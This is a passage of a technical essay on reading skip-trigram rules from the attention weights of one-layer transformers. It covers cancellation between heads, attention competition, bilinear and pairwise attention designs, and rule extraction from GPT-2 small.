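The model has learned both phrases without promoting "bay" after "in" or "mind" after "at". The direct-path correction in the previous section had to lower "bay" after every "in", but this method affects only texts that contain "keep".

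The head doesn't have to put all its attention on one of the two tokens. If "keep" gets a weight of 0.7 and "in" gets 0.3, the head subtracts 0.3 × 4 = 1.2, so "mind" still gains 2.8 and the gain for "bay" remains zero. Attention to unrelated tokens does more harm. If a text doesn't contain "keep" and a tenth of the head's attention goes to unrelated tokens, the head cancels only 3.6 of the 4, and the odds of "mind" after every "in" are about 50% too high.

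Preventing this takes large differences between scores. Suppose a text has 2,048 tokens, and every token other than "in" and "keep" has a score of 0. A single "in" needs a score of about 12.2 to get 99% of the attention when "keep" is absent, and "keep" needs about 16.8 to get 99% when it is present. If the text contains fifty equally scored copies of "in", the share of "keep" falls to about two thirds. The head can avoid this drop by using position to favour the current token over earlier copies of it, much as positional heads do.

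Cancelling pairs also uses up rank in the OV table. Each pair with its own current token and out token, such as "in → mind" or "at → bay", adds one to the rank, so a head of dimension 64 can cancel at most 64 such pairs exactly.

A current token that belongs to several phrases causes a new error. Suppose the model also learns "set … in → stone", so the direct path promotes both "mind" and "stone" after "in", and the head cancels both. An earlier "keep" then stops the head from cancelling either, and the model promotes "keep … in → stone". The model can correct this with an entry of −4 for "stone" in the "keep" column and −4 for "mind" in the "set" column. As a side effect, "keep" also lowers "stone" after "at", where "stone" is rare anyway.

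So a model with one head can avoid the bug for "keep". The bug is unavoidable only when the head promotes both words by attending to "keep". Training seems to produce such heads often, judging by how common the errors are in the published tables.

A likely reason is that the alternative works only if the errors of two parts of the model cancel. Early in training, the direct path learns how often "mind" follows "in" on average, as Im and colleagues' theory predicts. In the construction, it has to predict "mind" too strongly in almost every text, while the head learns to subtract the excess. Promoting "mind" from "keep" helps immediately, without this coordination. A real head also serves many source tokens, and few of them may be worth this much precision. In Anthropic's toy task there was little else to learn, so the training pressure to remove the errors was much stronger.

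### Using the absence of a token

In the two-head algorithm, head 1 attends to the current token only if there is no 0. Its OV entries for the current token can therefore depend on the absence of 0 from the rest of the text. Two researchers outside Anthropic found a more elaborate version of this in a toy model they called "OV-coherent".

In their task, the current token is always 0, and the text contains irrelevant tokens and two signal tokens from 1 to 4, which may be the same. Each of the ten possible pairs has its own out token. Unlike in the "keep" example, the current token doesn't vary, and what a source token should promote depends on the other source token.

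A one-layer model with two heads solved the task perfectly. Each head attended almost entirely to one signal token, following a fixed order of preference:

- Head 0 preferred 2, then 3, then 4, then 1.
- Head 1 preferred 1, then 4, then 3, then 2.

In a text containing 3 and 4, head 0 attends to 3, which it would not do if there were a 2. It can therefore leave out the pair (2, 3) and promote only (1, 3), (3, 3) and (3, 4). Head 1 attends to 4, which rules out a 1, so it promotes (2, 4), (3, 4) and (4, 4). (3, 4) is the only pair that both heads promote, and it gets the highest logit.

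The researchers presented this as superposition because two heads were handling ten outputs. A reader objected that one head could do the task if it had at least four dimensions. The head would attend equally to both signal tokens, and each token would promote every pair that contained it, with a little extra for the pair in which it appears twice. The right pair would then always score highest. On this view, the model had divided an easy computation between two heads, and the ten outputs were not competing for space.

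One of the researchers largely agreed. He said they had used the term "superposition" loosely and had known of the one-head solution before training anything, and that he was now less impressed by the work. But he pointed out that two heads with one dimension each could still solve the task, although the simple solution needs four dimensions. Models with larger heads also kept learning the orders of preference instead of the simple solution.

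The objection doesn't undermine that last finding. An OV entry may exist because the head attends to the source token only when certain other tokens are missing. Someone who read the column for 3 in head 0 without the QK table couldn't explain why it promotes (3, 4) but not (2, 3).

### Pulling shared rules apart

If a model has spread a rule over several heads, researchers can train a replacement that keeps the rules separate. Another group tried this with gated attention blocks, again on OV-incoherent skip-trigrams.

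Researchers replaced a trained attention layer with one that had twice as many heads. Each new head has an extra pair of query and key matrices. For each pair of positions, the head multiplies its attention weight by a gate, which is the dot product of the extra query and key, limited to the range from 0 to 1. They trained the new layer to reproduce the old layer's outputs, with a penalty for opening several heads' gates for the same pair of positions.

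In the main experiment, a model with four heads had learned five rules, from "0 … 1 → 6" to "0 … 5 → 10". Four of the rules were each in a single head, but the fifth, "0 … 4 → 9", needed all four. In the gated replacement, which had eight heads, each rule had its own head. For each rule, the right token still had the highest logit after any or all of the other heads were switched off. The method also worked for three rules in two heads and four rules in three heads, and for models whose weights the researchers had set by hand.

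These results show that a layer with more heads can produce the same outputs in a form that is easier to read, but not that the original layer contained five separate rules. When each rule has its own head, a head can attend to 0 only from 4 and promote 9, so it doesn't need to cancel anything. The original model may have used a quite different method, which the researchers did not investigate. They noticed only that its heads did not always attend fully to 0, although their explanation of superposition had assumed that they did.

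All the tests used sequences of about eleven tokens. The researchers also agreed with a reader that gating would not resolve every kind of sharing between heads, particularly across layers. *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition* (2025) has a similar aim in real language models.

### Multiplying the current token by the source token

A more direct remedy is to add a part whose output depends on the source, current and out tokens together. An ordinary MLP after the attention layer can do this. It receives the sum of the current token's embedding and the heads' outputs, so one of its neurons could activate only if the current token is "in" and a head has attended to "keep". But the neuron's nonlinear function makes such rules hard to read from the weights.

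Sharkey (2023), in *A technical note on bilinear layers for interpretability*, proposed using bilinear layers instead. Each hidden unit of a bilinear layer computes two weighted sums of its input x and multiplies them:

unit = (w · x)(v · x)

Suppose that a head attends to one source token with weight A. Write e for the embedding of the current token and s for W_OV times the embedding of the source token. The input is then x = e + As, and the unit becomes

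(w · e)(v · e) + A [(w · e)(v · s) + (w · s)(v · e)] + A² (w · s)(v · s)

The first term depends only on the current token, so it adds to the direct path. Apart from the attention weight, the last term depends only on the source token. The middle term multiplies a quantity that depends on the current token by one that depends on the source token. Since each unit also has its own effect on every logit, the middle term gives a value for each combination of current, source and output tokens.

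Two units are enough for "keep". In the first, w responds only to "in", v responds only to what the head copies from "keep", and the unit raises "mind" by 4. The second responds to "at" and "keep", and raises "bay" by 5. With the previous section's attention weights of 0.5 from "in" and 0.4 from "at", the right word gains 2.0 in each case (0.5 × 4 and 0.4 × 5) and the wrong one gains nothing. A head cannot produce this grid from the OV column for "keep".

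Sharkey's note is purely mathematical. It extends Elhage and colleagues' path expansion to a one-layer transformer with a bilinear MLP, and relies on Shazeer's earlier tests for evidence that such layers perform well. At around 120 million parameters, the bilinear layers did at least as well as standard MLPs but slightly worse than the best alternative.

Pearce, Dooms and Rigg (2024), in *Weight-based Decomposition*, trained a model of this kind on the TinyStories collection. It has one layer, eight heads, 22 million parameters and a vocabulary of 4,096 tokens. A full table of three-token combinations would have 69 billion entries, so they fixed a head and an out token. This left a table of source tokens against current tokens with about 17 million entries, and they read only the largest ones.

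For the quotation mark, 99 of one head's 100 largest entries were rules for opening a quotation, linking a verb of speech to a comma or colon. The entry was 3.79 for "saying" with a comma, 3.20 for "said" with a comma and 3.18 for "said" with a colon. A second head mostly closed quotations, with an entry of 18.67 for an earlier quotation mark followed by a comma. It also had an entry of 8.12 for an earlier quotation mark and "say", which seems to help open a new quotation in a text that already contains one.

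The lists are unusually clean and come straight from the weights, but they don't show whether the design removes skip-trigram bugs. "Said … , → quotation mark" and "said … : → quotation mark" have the same out token, so an ordinary head could implement both without errors. A proper test would fix the source token and check whether different current tokens promote different words, as "in" and "at" should after "keep".

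Pearce and colleagues also found that, for the out token "swim", a strong component of the MLP lowers the word's logit in texts containing words related to swimming. They saw the same pattern for other out tokens. They suggest, but did not test, that the MLP cancels crude skip-trigram predictions from the attention heads and replaces them with better ones that use more of the text. If so, the heads of such a model could contain many bugs that have little effect on its predictions.

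Bilinear layers can also be used in models larger than toy ones. Pearce and colleagues converted the MLPs of TinyLlama, a 1.1-billion-parameter model, to bilinear layers by training it further without their nonlinear function. After 500 million tokens, its loss on new text was 2.35 and still falling, compared with 2.29 for the original architecture after 105 million tokens of the same training. A follow-up, *Bilinear MLPs enable weight-based mechanistic interpretability* (2024), describes bilinear layers as a drop-in replacement for ordinary MLPs.

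### Attending to two tokens at once

It is also possible to put the three-way term inside the attention head. Ustaomeroglu and Qu (2025), in *A Theoretical Study of (Hyper) Self-Attention through the Lens of Interactions*, introduced HyperAttention, in which a head attends to pairs of tokens. The score for the current position i and the source positions j and k is

score_ijk = Σ_d q_id k_jd k_kd

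where q is a query, the other two factors are keys, and d runs over their dimensions. The softmax runs over all pairs (j, k). For each pair, the head multiplies the two value vectors entry by entry, so what it adds depends on both source tokens.

An appendix to their paper discusses the skip-trigram bug by name. In their example, "keep the deadline in", the head can attend to "keep" and "deadline" as a pair. It can then promote "mind" without doing so in every text that contains "keep". They argue that this avoids promoting "bay".

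The example is not convincing, because "keep the deadline at bay" is also good English. The pair "keep" and "deadline" has the same OV entries whatever the current token is. If the head attends to this pair from both "in" and "at", it will promote both "mind" and "bay" after each, so the same bug occurs with a pair of tokens as the source.

HyperAttention solves the problem by letting a head's out tokens depend on the current token. Each value comes from a pair of tokens, and one of them can be the current token. The pair "keep" and "in" can then promote "mind", while the pair "keep" and "at" promotes "bay".

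Ustaomeroglu and Qu proved that a layer of this type can represent any three-way interaction if it has no softmax and its embedding dimension is as large as the vocabulary. Their language experiment measured only perplexity, the exponential of the average loss. In models with one layer, one head and a window of 256 tokens, perplexity fell from 62.28 with ordinary attention to 51.26 with HyperAttention. A version with separate matrices for the two source tokens, and so slightly more parameters, reached 48.50. These are large improvements, equivalent to 0.19 and 0.25 nats per token, but the experiment doesn't show how much of them comes from removing skip-trigram bugs, because a head that can attend to pairs has many other uses.

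The main drawback of attending to pairs is the amount of computation. If we ignore the restriction to earlier positions, an ordinary head computes about 4 million scores for a text of 2,048 tokens, and a head that attends to pairs computes 8.6 billion. Ustaomeroglu and Qu describe an approximation whose computation grows in proportion to the length of the text, but they ran their language experiment without it.

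*Linearized 2-Simplicial Attention* (2026) uses a similar score and shows that, for a fixed second source token, the score is an ordinary dot product with a modified query. *Beyond Pairwise Attention* (2026) runs ordinary attention and attention to pairs side by side and combines the results. Both designs multiply two value vectors, so they too could store separate out tokens for "keep" with "in" and "keep" with "at".

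Heads like these would be harder to read than ordinary ones because their QK and OV tables would be three-dimensional, with an entry for every combination of three tokens. As with the bilinear model, a reader would have to fix one token and read one slice at a time.

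## Where the tables and the running model disagree

Attention weights sum to one, so the source tokens in a text compete for them. This competition lets a one-layer model do things that no list of skip-trigrams describes. The 2023 essay that prompted Olah's comment on the word "independent" made this objection with an example small enough to check by hand, and later work gives some idea of how much the competition matters in trained models.

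### Four strings that no list of skip-trigrams can fit

The example is a language with only four texts:

| First token | Second token | Current token | Next token |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | C | Q | T |
| A | D | Q | F |
| B | C | Q | F |
| B | D | Q | T |

No single earlier token helps predict whether T or F comes next, because the two are equally likely after an A, B, C or D. The prediction requires both earlier tokens, and a skip-trigram contains only one of them.

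Adding several skip-trigrams together doesn't help either. Let a be the amount by which all the rules with source A and current token Q raise T above F, and define b, c and d in the same way for the other three letters. Let k be the contribution of everything that depends on Q alone, including the direct path. To get all four strings right, the model needs

a + c + k > 0

b + d + k > 0

a + d + k < 0

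b + c + k < 0

Adding the first two lines gives a + b + c + d + 2k > 0, but adding the last two gives a + b + c + d + 2k < 0, which is a contradiction. Letting the rules depend on position doesn't remove the contradiction, because each letter always appears in the same place. The sum with the lowest average loss gives T and F a probability of one half each in every case.

A one-layer model with two heads has no trouble with the task. Suppose the heads have these scores and OV entries when the current token is Q:

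| Source token | Head 1 score | Head 1 effect | Head 2 score | Head 2 effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | none | 10 | none |
| B | 10 | none | 0 | none |
| C | 5 | +4 to T | 5 | +4 to F |
| D | 5 | +4 to F | 5 | +4 to T |
| Q | 0 | none | 0 | none |

In the string that starts "A C Q", head 1 gives C a weight of e^5 / (e^5 + 2) = 0.987 and adds 3.95 to T. Head 2 gives 99.3% of its attention to A, where it picks up nothing, and adds only 0.03 to F through the little that is left for C. T finishes ahead by 3.92, which makes its probability 98% if T and F are the only candidates. Replace A with B and the heads swap roles. Now head 1 spends its attention on B, head 2 attends to C, and F is ahead by 3.92. The two strings with D work the same way. (The essay used scores of plus and minus 100,000, so that every weight was effectively 0 or 1.)

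The model works because of a QK score of 10 for A in one head and for B in the other, which the usual way of reading these tables misses. The published lists rank tokens by multiplying the largest QK entry in a column by the largest OV entry. A and B have empty OV columns, so they would score zero and come last. Head 1 also contains the rules "C … Q → T" and "D … Q → F", and head 2 contains the same two rules with T and F exchanged. These rules cancel when added up, so a reader who relied on them would wrongly conclude that the model had learned nothing.

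For any one of these strings, the logits are still linear in the tokens if the attention weights are frozen. But the weights differ from string to string, and the model relies on those differences to solve the task.

### Why it takes two heads

One head and the direct path can't solve this task, whatever their entries. Let s_j be the score of the token at position j, v_j the amount by which its OV column favours T over F, and k the direct path's preference. With a single head, T leads F by

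k + Σ_j e^(s_j) v_j / Σ_j e^(s_j)

We only need the sign of this expression, and multiplying by the positive total Σ_j e^(s_j) doesn't change the sign. The result is

Σ_j e^(s_j) (v_j + k)

Each source token now contributes a fixed amount, whatever the other tokens are, so the four inequalities again lead to a contradiction. A model with one head therefore ranks any two out tokens by summing these amounts over the source tokens, although the amounts aren't products of table entries. The sizes of its logits still depend on how the source tokens compete for attention.

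Two heads have two different totals. Multiplying by both gives products of terms from different tokens, such as B with D, and the four strings require these interactions.

Rules with one more token, such as "B … D … Q → T", would fix this example, but longer rules are not a general solution. According to the essay, given unlimited heads and vocabulary, one can build a task for any fixed rule length that a one-layer model solves and rules of that length can't, because the softmax makes each attention weight depend on all the scores.

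The essay's two heads were constructed rather than trained, though its author expected ordinary training to find them easily. Similar behaviour has appeared in trained models. In *An OV Coherent Toy Model of Attention Head Superposition*, the heads followed fixed orders of preference among signal tokens, and in Anthropic's two-head algorithm, one head cancels the other unless a certain token is present. Both results come from artificial tasks that reward the behaviour.

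### Heads that switch themselves off

The essay's example for ordinary language is a hypothetical head that looks for nouns in news articles and promotes related nouns. The same words can appear in a Python file, where these associations don't help. The head could avoid promoting related nouns there by attending strongly to Python keywords, such as "def", and adding nothing to the output when it does.

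Some invented numbers show how complete the switch could be. Suppose a noun has an attention score of 5 and 100 other tokens each have a score of 0. The noun gets 60% of the attention, and if its OV entry for some related word is 4, the head raises that word's logit by 2.4. Now add one "def" with a score of 8 and an empty OV column. The noun's share falls to 4.6%, and the head raises the related word's logit by only 0.18. With five copies of "def", the noun's share is about 1%. The noun's entries in both tables would still show a strong rule, with no sign that it stops working in code.

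Some heads are active on one kind of text and idle on another. In *Active-Dormant Attention Heads*, Guo, Pai and colleagues (2024) found one in layer 16 of Meta's language model Llama 2-7B. The head spread its attention over the text on code from GitHub, but on Wikipedia articles it attended almost entirely to the special token at the start. That token's value vector is very small, so the head added almost nothing. Setting the head's output to zero made the model clearly worse at predicting code but had little effect on Wikipedia.

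This head differs from the one in the essay because the vector at the current position can contain information about the whole text by layer 16. The head can therefore give the start token a high score when the text is prose. In a one-layer model, the score from "in" to the start token is the same in a news article as in a Python file, apart from any effect of position, so the start token can only serve as a default that receives the attention when nothing else in the text scores higher.

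Guo and colleagues' smallest model behaves in this way. It has one layer, with a single head and an MLP, and they trained it on strings in which each character usually depends on the one before. After any of three trigger characters ("t", "e" and the space), the next character was instead a copy of the one before the trigger. The trained head attended to the previous character when the current one was a trigger, and to the start token otherwise. So the current token alone determined whether the head was on or off, and one could read this from that token's row of the QK table.

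*Sink vs. diagonal patterns as mechanisms for attention switch and oversmoothing prevention* (Súkeník, Lampert and colleagues, 2026) proves that, under mild conditions checked in pretrained models, a head adds nothing at a position exactly when that position attends to the first token. This counts against the keyword version as a common mechanism. But a one-layer head that had to switch off for a whole type of text, whatever the current token, would need something like the keywords, because it has no other way to detect the type.

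High attention doesn't prove that a head affects the model's output, so *Identifying and Evaluating Inactive Heads in Pretrained LLMs* (2025) judges heads by their value vectors and outputs as well as their attention weights.

### Olah's reply

Olah welcomed the example and described the behaviour as competition between skip-trigrams. He had known that they compete for attention but hadn't realised that this could produce such a result. He compared a head to proteins, which bind to one another with different affinities. A protein with a higher affinity can block one with a lower affinity, so a table of affinities doesn't directly show which proteins will bind in a mixture. Biologists still treat the affinities as correct, but allow for blocking when they use them.

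In the Python example, the tables contain everything needed to predict the switch. Putting the scores for the noun and for "def" into the softmax gives 4.6%. The error comes from treating the noun's entry as a rule that applies in every text.

The two sides agree on more than the essay's title suggests. Both accept that the expanded equation is exact, that the softmax makes source tokens interact, and that a sum of skip-trigrams can't reproduce the four strings. Olah regretted any impression that the 2021 paper claimed otherwise, and he planned to add a clarification. The sentence about an ensemble of skip-trigram models is false if read as a mathematical equivalence, and nobody in the discussion defended that reading.

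The 2021 paper and the essay disagree about whether the tables amount to an understanding of the model. The paper compared the expanded model to a giant linear regression or a large database, whose workings are no mystery even though nobody could hold all of it in their head. The essay sets a higher standard, under which a parameter is understandable only if one can tell what it does without studying the other parameters or the data. The score of 5 for C in the example does not meet this standard, because its effect depends entirely on whether a token with a score of 10 is present.

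This reflects a larger disagreement about data. The essay expresses doubt that anyone will understand models without reference to the texts they process, and argues that researchers should accept this and plan for it. Olah uses data too, but distinguishes two kinds of account. For a mixture of proteins, a "global story" lists all the affinities and can predict odd behaviour in new conditions. An "on distribution story" lists only which proteins block which in practice, and may fail when the mixture changes. Olah once looked only at arithmetic expressions to study how language models do arithmetic. He saw clear patterns at once, but on the full range of training text, the components turned out to do other things as well, which were often their main function.

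I think this part of the dispute is smaller than it looks for one-layer models. The tables and the softmax together give a global account, and the data determine which interactions occur. There are far too many possible combinations of tokens to list the interactions without data, but one can predict the result for any particular text from the tables alone.

### Other departures from a plain list

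Another participant in the discussion thought one-layer models clearly do more than skip-trigrams and listed, as guesses, several mechanisms they probably use.

The simplest is a penalty for distance. "Keep … in → mind" is useful when "keep" is a few words back and mostly noise when it is 500 words back, so a head might lower the score of distant tokens. When no "keep" is in range, the penalty would make the head attend to whatever tokens are nearby. A high score for the start token prevents this by absorbing the attention.

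Rules can also form a hierarchy, where one source token stops another rule from working, much as B stops head 1 from using C.

Repeated source tokens are a third case. The effect of repeating a token A depends on how its attention score compares with the scores of other tokens. Suppose that only the start token and copies of A matter. If the start token has a score of 0 and A has 10, a single A gets 99.995% of the attention, so further copies add almost nothing. If the start token has 5 and A has 0, one copy gets 0.7%, two get 1.3% and ten get 6.3%, so the effect grows almost in proportion to the number of copies. The head detects whether A is present in the first case and roughly counts its copies in the second, though A's OV column could be identical in both.

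A head could also detect the type of text. Tokens such as "yield", "return" or a new line with two tabs are much more common in Python than elsewhere. If every current token attends to them, and they all promote tokens that are frequent in Python, the head shifts the model's predictions toward Python. Each table entry is still loosely a skip-trigram, but the current token hardly matters, and the total effect levels off once the context contains a few such tokens.

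The last suggestion, a "skip bigram", relies on a previous-token head. After the token "'t", for example, it helps to know whether the word began with "can" or "don".

### Rules extracted from GPT-2

The essay mentions that participants in REMIX, a research programme run by the nonprofit Redwood Research, tried to find out how well such rules describe a trained language model. They informally concluded that bigrams and skip-trigrams describe the model somewhat, but not excellently. This conclusion came without figures, so it is weak evidence.

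In *Extracting Rule-Based Descriptions of Attention Features in Transformers*, Friedman, Bhaskar and colleagues (2025) give a more systematic answer for GPT-2 small, which has 12 layers of 12 heads. The model also has MLPs, and the inputs to its later layers contain much more than token embeddings, so the first-layer results apply most closely to the models discussed here.

The study used features from sparse autoencoders as its units instead of tokens. These autoencoders are small networks trained to rewrite a vector as a sum of a few directions, called features, chosen from a long learned list. Many features respond to something recognisable, such as the word "If" or the names of vehicles. One autoencoder supplied 24,576 input features for the vectors a head reads. For each head, another autoencoder, trained on the vectors that head produces, supplied 2,048 output features. A rule has the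 form "source feature … current feature → output feature". It resembles a skip-trigram but ends in one of the head's output features instead of a next token, so the study doesn't test predictions about logits.

The extraction followed the logic of the two tables:

1. For an output feature, they took the 100 source features that promote it most when attended to (the counterpart of a large OV entry).
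2. For each of those, they took the 100 current features with the highest attention scores (the counterpart of a large QK entry), which gave 10,000 pairs.
3. They ranked the pairs, either by the product of the two numbers or by how strongly each pair affected the output feature on a small set of training texts.
4. They kept the top pairs as the description, and predicted that the output feature would be active if any of them matched the text.

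A single rule was nearly enough for one feature in the first layer, which was active at "then" when "If" had appeared earlier. Another feature responded to words such as "sober", "cruise" and "seat" after an earlier "vehicle" or "truck", and needed a longer list of rules.

Friedman and colleagues tested 100 features from each head on a mixture of texts where the feature was strongly active and texts where it was inactive. They measured precision, the share of predicted activations that were real, and recall, the share of real activations that the rules predicted. Adding rules improved the descriptions, and about 100 rules described most of the features well. Ranking the pairs using training texts gave higher recall with fewer rules than ranking by the weights alone, but lower precision. Features in later layers needed more rules and still had worse scores.

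The advantage in recall fits the essay's point about data, since the largest products in the tables aren't always the pairs that matter in real text. The precision figures are probably too high, because Friedman and colleagues chose the inactive texts at random, and a random text seldom contains the tokens in a rule. They acknowledge that their test rarely includes the hard cases, where a rule matches but the feature stays inactive.

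### Absence rules and counting rules

They looked separately for those hard cases, called absence rules, in which a token's presence suppresses an output. For instance, a Canadian city followed by "speaks" might promote "English", except when the city is Montreal. To find candidates, they took the strongest rule for each output feature and searched for a distractor, a source feature that has a higher attention score from the same current feature but lowers the output.

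Distractors were common, but the paper is inconsistent about how common. In different places, it says that over a fourth, over a third, and a majority of features have one. Some of the difference may come from which layers it counts, because the share rises with depth. The criterion is also loose, since any of 24,576 features counts as a distractor if its score is higher and its effect is even slightly below zero.

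In their own example, one first-layer feature is active at "com" after "://", as at the end of a web address, but stays inactive if the address contains "twitter". The attention score of "twitter" is 0.097, against 0.079 for "://", but its direct effect on the feature is only −0.007, against +0.119. "Twitter" keeps the feature inactive almost entirely by taking attention away from "://", as B does in the four strings, so someone who read only the OV side would dismiss "twitter" as irrelevant.

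How often a distractor is present matters for prediction. Among texts that matched a rule, between 5% and 25% also contained its distractor, and the output feature was less active on average in those texts. The main distractor was therefore absent from at least three quarters of the matching texts, which is encouraging for anyone who reads rules from the tables. However, this result covers only one distractor for each feature, and the 64-token texts used here have less room for distractors than texts of 2,048 tokens.

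To check that the distractors were the cause, Friedman and colleagues took texts that matched a first-layer rule and added one to four copies of the distractor token at the front. The output feature became less active with each added copy.

They also isolated a few counting rules, which depend on the number of matching tokens. One feature in the first layer tended to be more active when "games" appeared several times in the text. A start token that absorbs spare attention could produce this, as in the example where ten copies of A get about ten times as much attention as one. A head can also compare two counts if one token raises the output and another lowers it, for example to check that every opening bracket has a closing one. These few examples don't show how common such rules are.

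### Proving what the tables imply

A stricter test of the tables is whether they can be used to prove something about the model. Gross and colleagues tried this in 2024 with their 151 one-head models, which output the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. Running a model on all 64^4 (about 17 million) possible inputs proves its accuracy exactly, but requires no understanding of how it works. Gross and colleagues wanted shorter proofs that use the tables and still guarantee a minimum accuracy across all inputs.

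Their first shortcut deals with competition for attention. Fix the largest number in the list, the current number and some wrong answer. By the argument given earlier for one head, the sign of the right answer's lead over the wrong one is the sign of a sum with one term for each source token:

F(largest) + F(current) + F(x) + F(y)

where x and y are the other two numbers. This is the average of the same sum with x in both places and the same sum with y in both places. If the model beats the wrong answer in each of those simpler lists, it must also beat it in the mixed one. So it is enough to check lists with at most three different numbers, while assuming the worst about their order.

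| Method | Guaranteed accuracy | Approximate number of operations |
|---|---|---|
| Run every list | 0.9992 | 140 trillion |
| Check lists with at most three different numbers | 0.9531 | 34 million |
| Avoid going through all combinations of three numbers | 0.702 | 2 million |

The second method needs about four million times less computation than the first and loses less than five percentage points. This strongly supports Olah's view that the tables remain the right description once one accounts for the competition. "The head attends to larger numbers and copies them" is a good summary of the tables, but the third kind of proof, which is based on that summary, loses another 25 points because every small departure from it has to count against the model.

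The QK table of the models Gross and colleagues studied is almost entirely one pattern, about 600 times as strong as the next. They simplified each of the matrices behind the table separately and bounded the total error by assuming that the leftover errors combined in the worst possible way. This bound was orders of magnitude larger than the real error, so the proof guaranteed nothing useful. They found no short explanation of why the errors don't add up this way in practice.

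The averaging step requires a single head. With two heads, the right answer's lead contains products of terms from different tokens, and a model can be right on both simpler lists but wrong on the mixed one. Such proofs are harder still for language. People previously had to write one by hand for each model and task. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) describes how one could build them automatically, but its guarantees for whole language models are still vacuous.

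### Finding the name that is not repeated

Dahiya and Blondin's sentence about Mary, John and a drink is an example of a common test called indirect object identification. Adhikari reduced each input to three names and two special tokens. Given a sequence such as "John Mary Mary" or "John Mary John", the model has to output the name that isn't repeated. With six names to choose from, there are 60 possible inputs.

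A one-layer model with one head failed, giving each of the two names in the text a probability of about one half. A model with two heads and the same number of parameters reached 100% accuracy. Its first head attended to the first two names and copied both. Its second head's output pointed roughly in the direction of the right name minus the wrong one. The sum of the two heads' outputs strongly favors the right name, because the contributions to the wrong name largely cancel.

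Adhikari presents the task as beyond what skip-trigrams can do, but that depends on whether the rules can use position. Suppose they can't, and each occurrence of a name adds v to that name's logit and w to the logit of every other name. The right name, which appears once, gets v + 2w, the repeated name gets 2v + w, and a name that isn't in the text gets 3w. The right name beats the repeated one only if w > v and beats the absent one only if v > w, so no choice of v and w makes it beat both.

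Positional information makes the task easy. The model can raise each of the first two names by 1 and lower the third by 1, which leaves the right name at 1 and all the others at 0. One head can't do both, because its OV column for "Mary" either raises "Mary" or lowers it, wherever the name appears. The same limitation produces "keep … in → bay", and it explains, without appealing to competition, why the second head was necessary. The trained model seems to work in roughly this way, since its second head attends mainly to the third position when all the names have the same embedding.

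A one-layer head can't compare the third name with the first two, although the attention maps suggest that the second head does. On average, it attends to the third name and to whichever of the first two is not repeated. But its score for "John" in first place doesn't depend on the third name, and neither does its score for "Mary" in second place, so the ratio of the two attention weights is the same in "John Mary John" as in "John Mary Mary".

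The averages can still differ because of the softmax. Suppose a head ranks the six names in a fixed order and gives nearly all its attention to the higher-ranked name in the text, wherever it appears. If the unrepeated name ranks higher, it gets nearly all the attention, but if the repeated name does, its two copies get about half each. Averaged over all pairs, the unrepeated name gets about one half and each copy of the repeated name about one quarter. A map of these averages would make the head appear to find the right answer, although it only follows its fixed order.

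The same caution applies to a version that Adhikari trained without position vectors. It reached about 70% accuracy, and both heads attended most to the right name on average. A plain sum can't fully solve the task without positions, so competition may account for part of that accuracy, but we can't tell from the average attention map.

### A checklist for testing a rule

Before relying on a skip-trigram such as "keep … in → mind", one can test it in four steps:

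1. **Find texts where it should fire.** Search ordinary text for "in" with an earlier "keep", and record how much attention "keep" actually gets. Where the weight is small, note which tokens took the attention instead. Include texts in which "mind" doesn't come next.
2. **Insert competing tokens.** Look along the QK row for "in" for source tokens with higher scores than "keep", especially ones with little effect on "mind". Put one of them into the text and see how far the logit of "mind" falls. Then repeat the test with a neutral token in the same place, since any insertion lengthens the text and shifts positions.
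3. **Remove the head.** Set its output to zero, hold the divisor of the final layer normalisation fixed, and measure how the logit of "mind" changes relative to the average logit. Repeat this with the other heads, alone and in pairs, in case one of them duplicates or cancels the rule.
4. **Compare the predicted change with the actual one.** With an attention weight of 0.5 and an OV entry of 4, "keep" should add 2.0 to the logit of "mind", before the final normalisation. Suppose that removing the head lowers the logit by only 0.5. If the weight in this text was really 0.1, then "keep" supplied 0.4 and other source tokens the remaining 0.1, and competition explains the shortfall. If the weight was 0.5 as expected, the other source tokens must have lowered "mind" by 1.5, and their OV columns are the next place to look.

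## Reading such rules in larger models

The two tables exactly describe a one-layer attention-only model because its heads read plain token embeddings and their output goes straight to the unembedding. In a model with more layers or MLPs, each head meets at most one of these conditions.

In a model with two layers of 12 heads and no MLPs, the input to a second-layer head at each position is the sum of the token's embedding and the outputs of the 12 first-layer heads. The attention score is bilinear, so these 13 parts give 13 × 13 = 169 terms, and the QK table covers only one of them. An induction head relies on another, which compares the current token with what a first-layer head has copied to the source position. MLPs make the rules harder still to read, because their output doesn't divide into one part for each token.

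First-layer heads still read plain embeddings, but their OV tables show only the part of their effect that reaches the logits directly. In GPT-2 small, twelve MLPs and the heads in the eleven later layers also read what a first-layer head writes. These later components can amplify it, cancel it or use it for something unrelated to the next token.

### GPT-2 small's first layer

GPT-2 small has 12 heads in its first layer. They read the sum of a token embedding and a position vector, so their attention scores still split into terms for tokens and positions. Kamoda, Heinzerling and colleagues wrote out the exact split in *Weight-based Analysis of Detokenization in Language Models* (2025). It has four terms for the combinations of token and position, and two terms from the query bias that favour certain source tokens or source positions whatever the current token is. Because GPT-2 normalises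 the sum of the token and position vectors, the formula also divides by the standard deviations of these sums.

The term that pairs the current token with the source token corresponds to the QK table, and many of its largest entries are easy to read. In head 4, the highest-scoring source token for "tarian" is "Liber", and for "iens" it is " sap". In head 7, the top three source tokens for " Jackson" are " Peter", " Jesse" and " Michael". These heads rejoin words and names that the tokeniser has split, a process researchers call detokenisation.

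Such a pair has a source token and a current token but no obvious out token, since no particular token has to follow "Libertarian". The head's output probably encodes which word the pieces form, for later layers to use, so a list of the next tokens it promotes would not show what the rule does.

Kamoda and colleagues also measured how well each head's token term picks out real pairs. Their score, the AUROC, is the probability that the term ranks a token that forms a pair with the current token above one that doesn't, so 0.5 is chance. Head 7 averages 0.88 and head 11 averages 0.81, while heads 1 and 5 average only 0.40 and 0.29. Heads 1 and 5 score low because they attend to earlier copies of the current token, and a token seldom forms a word with itself. *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) reaches the same conclusion about head 5 using a different method,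 since nine of the ten features it examined for that head detect duplicate tokens.

One can also combine the six terms into two factors. For a given current token and position, three terms depend on the source token and three on the source position. If T_j is the sum of the first three and P_j the sum of the others, the softmax gives

A_ij = p_j f_j / Σ_k p_k f_k, where p_j = e^(P_j) and f_j = e^(T_j)

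The position factor p_j shows how the head would divide its attention if every token were the same. The token factor f_j raises or lowers each source token's share. Layer normalisation makes this separation approximate, but its divisor varies by at most about 15% between tokens.

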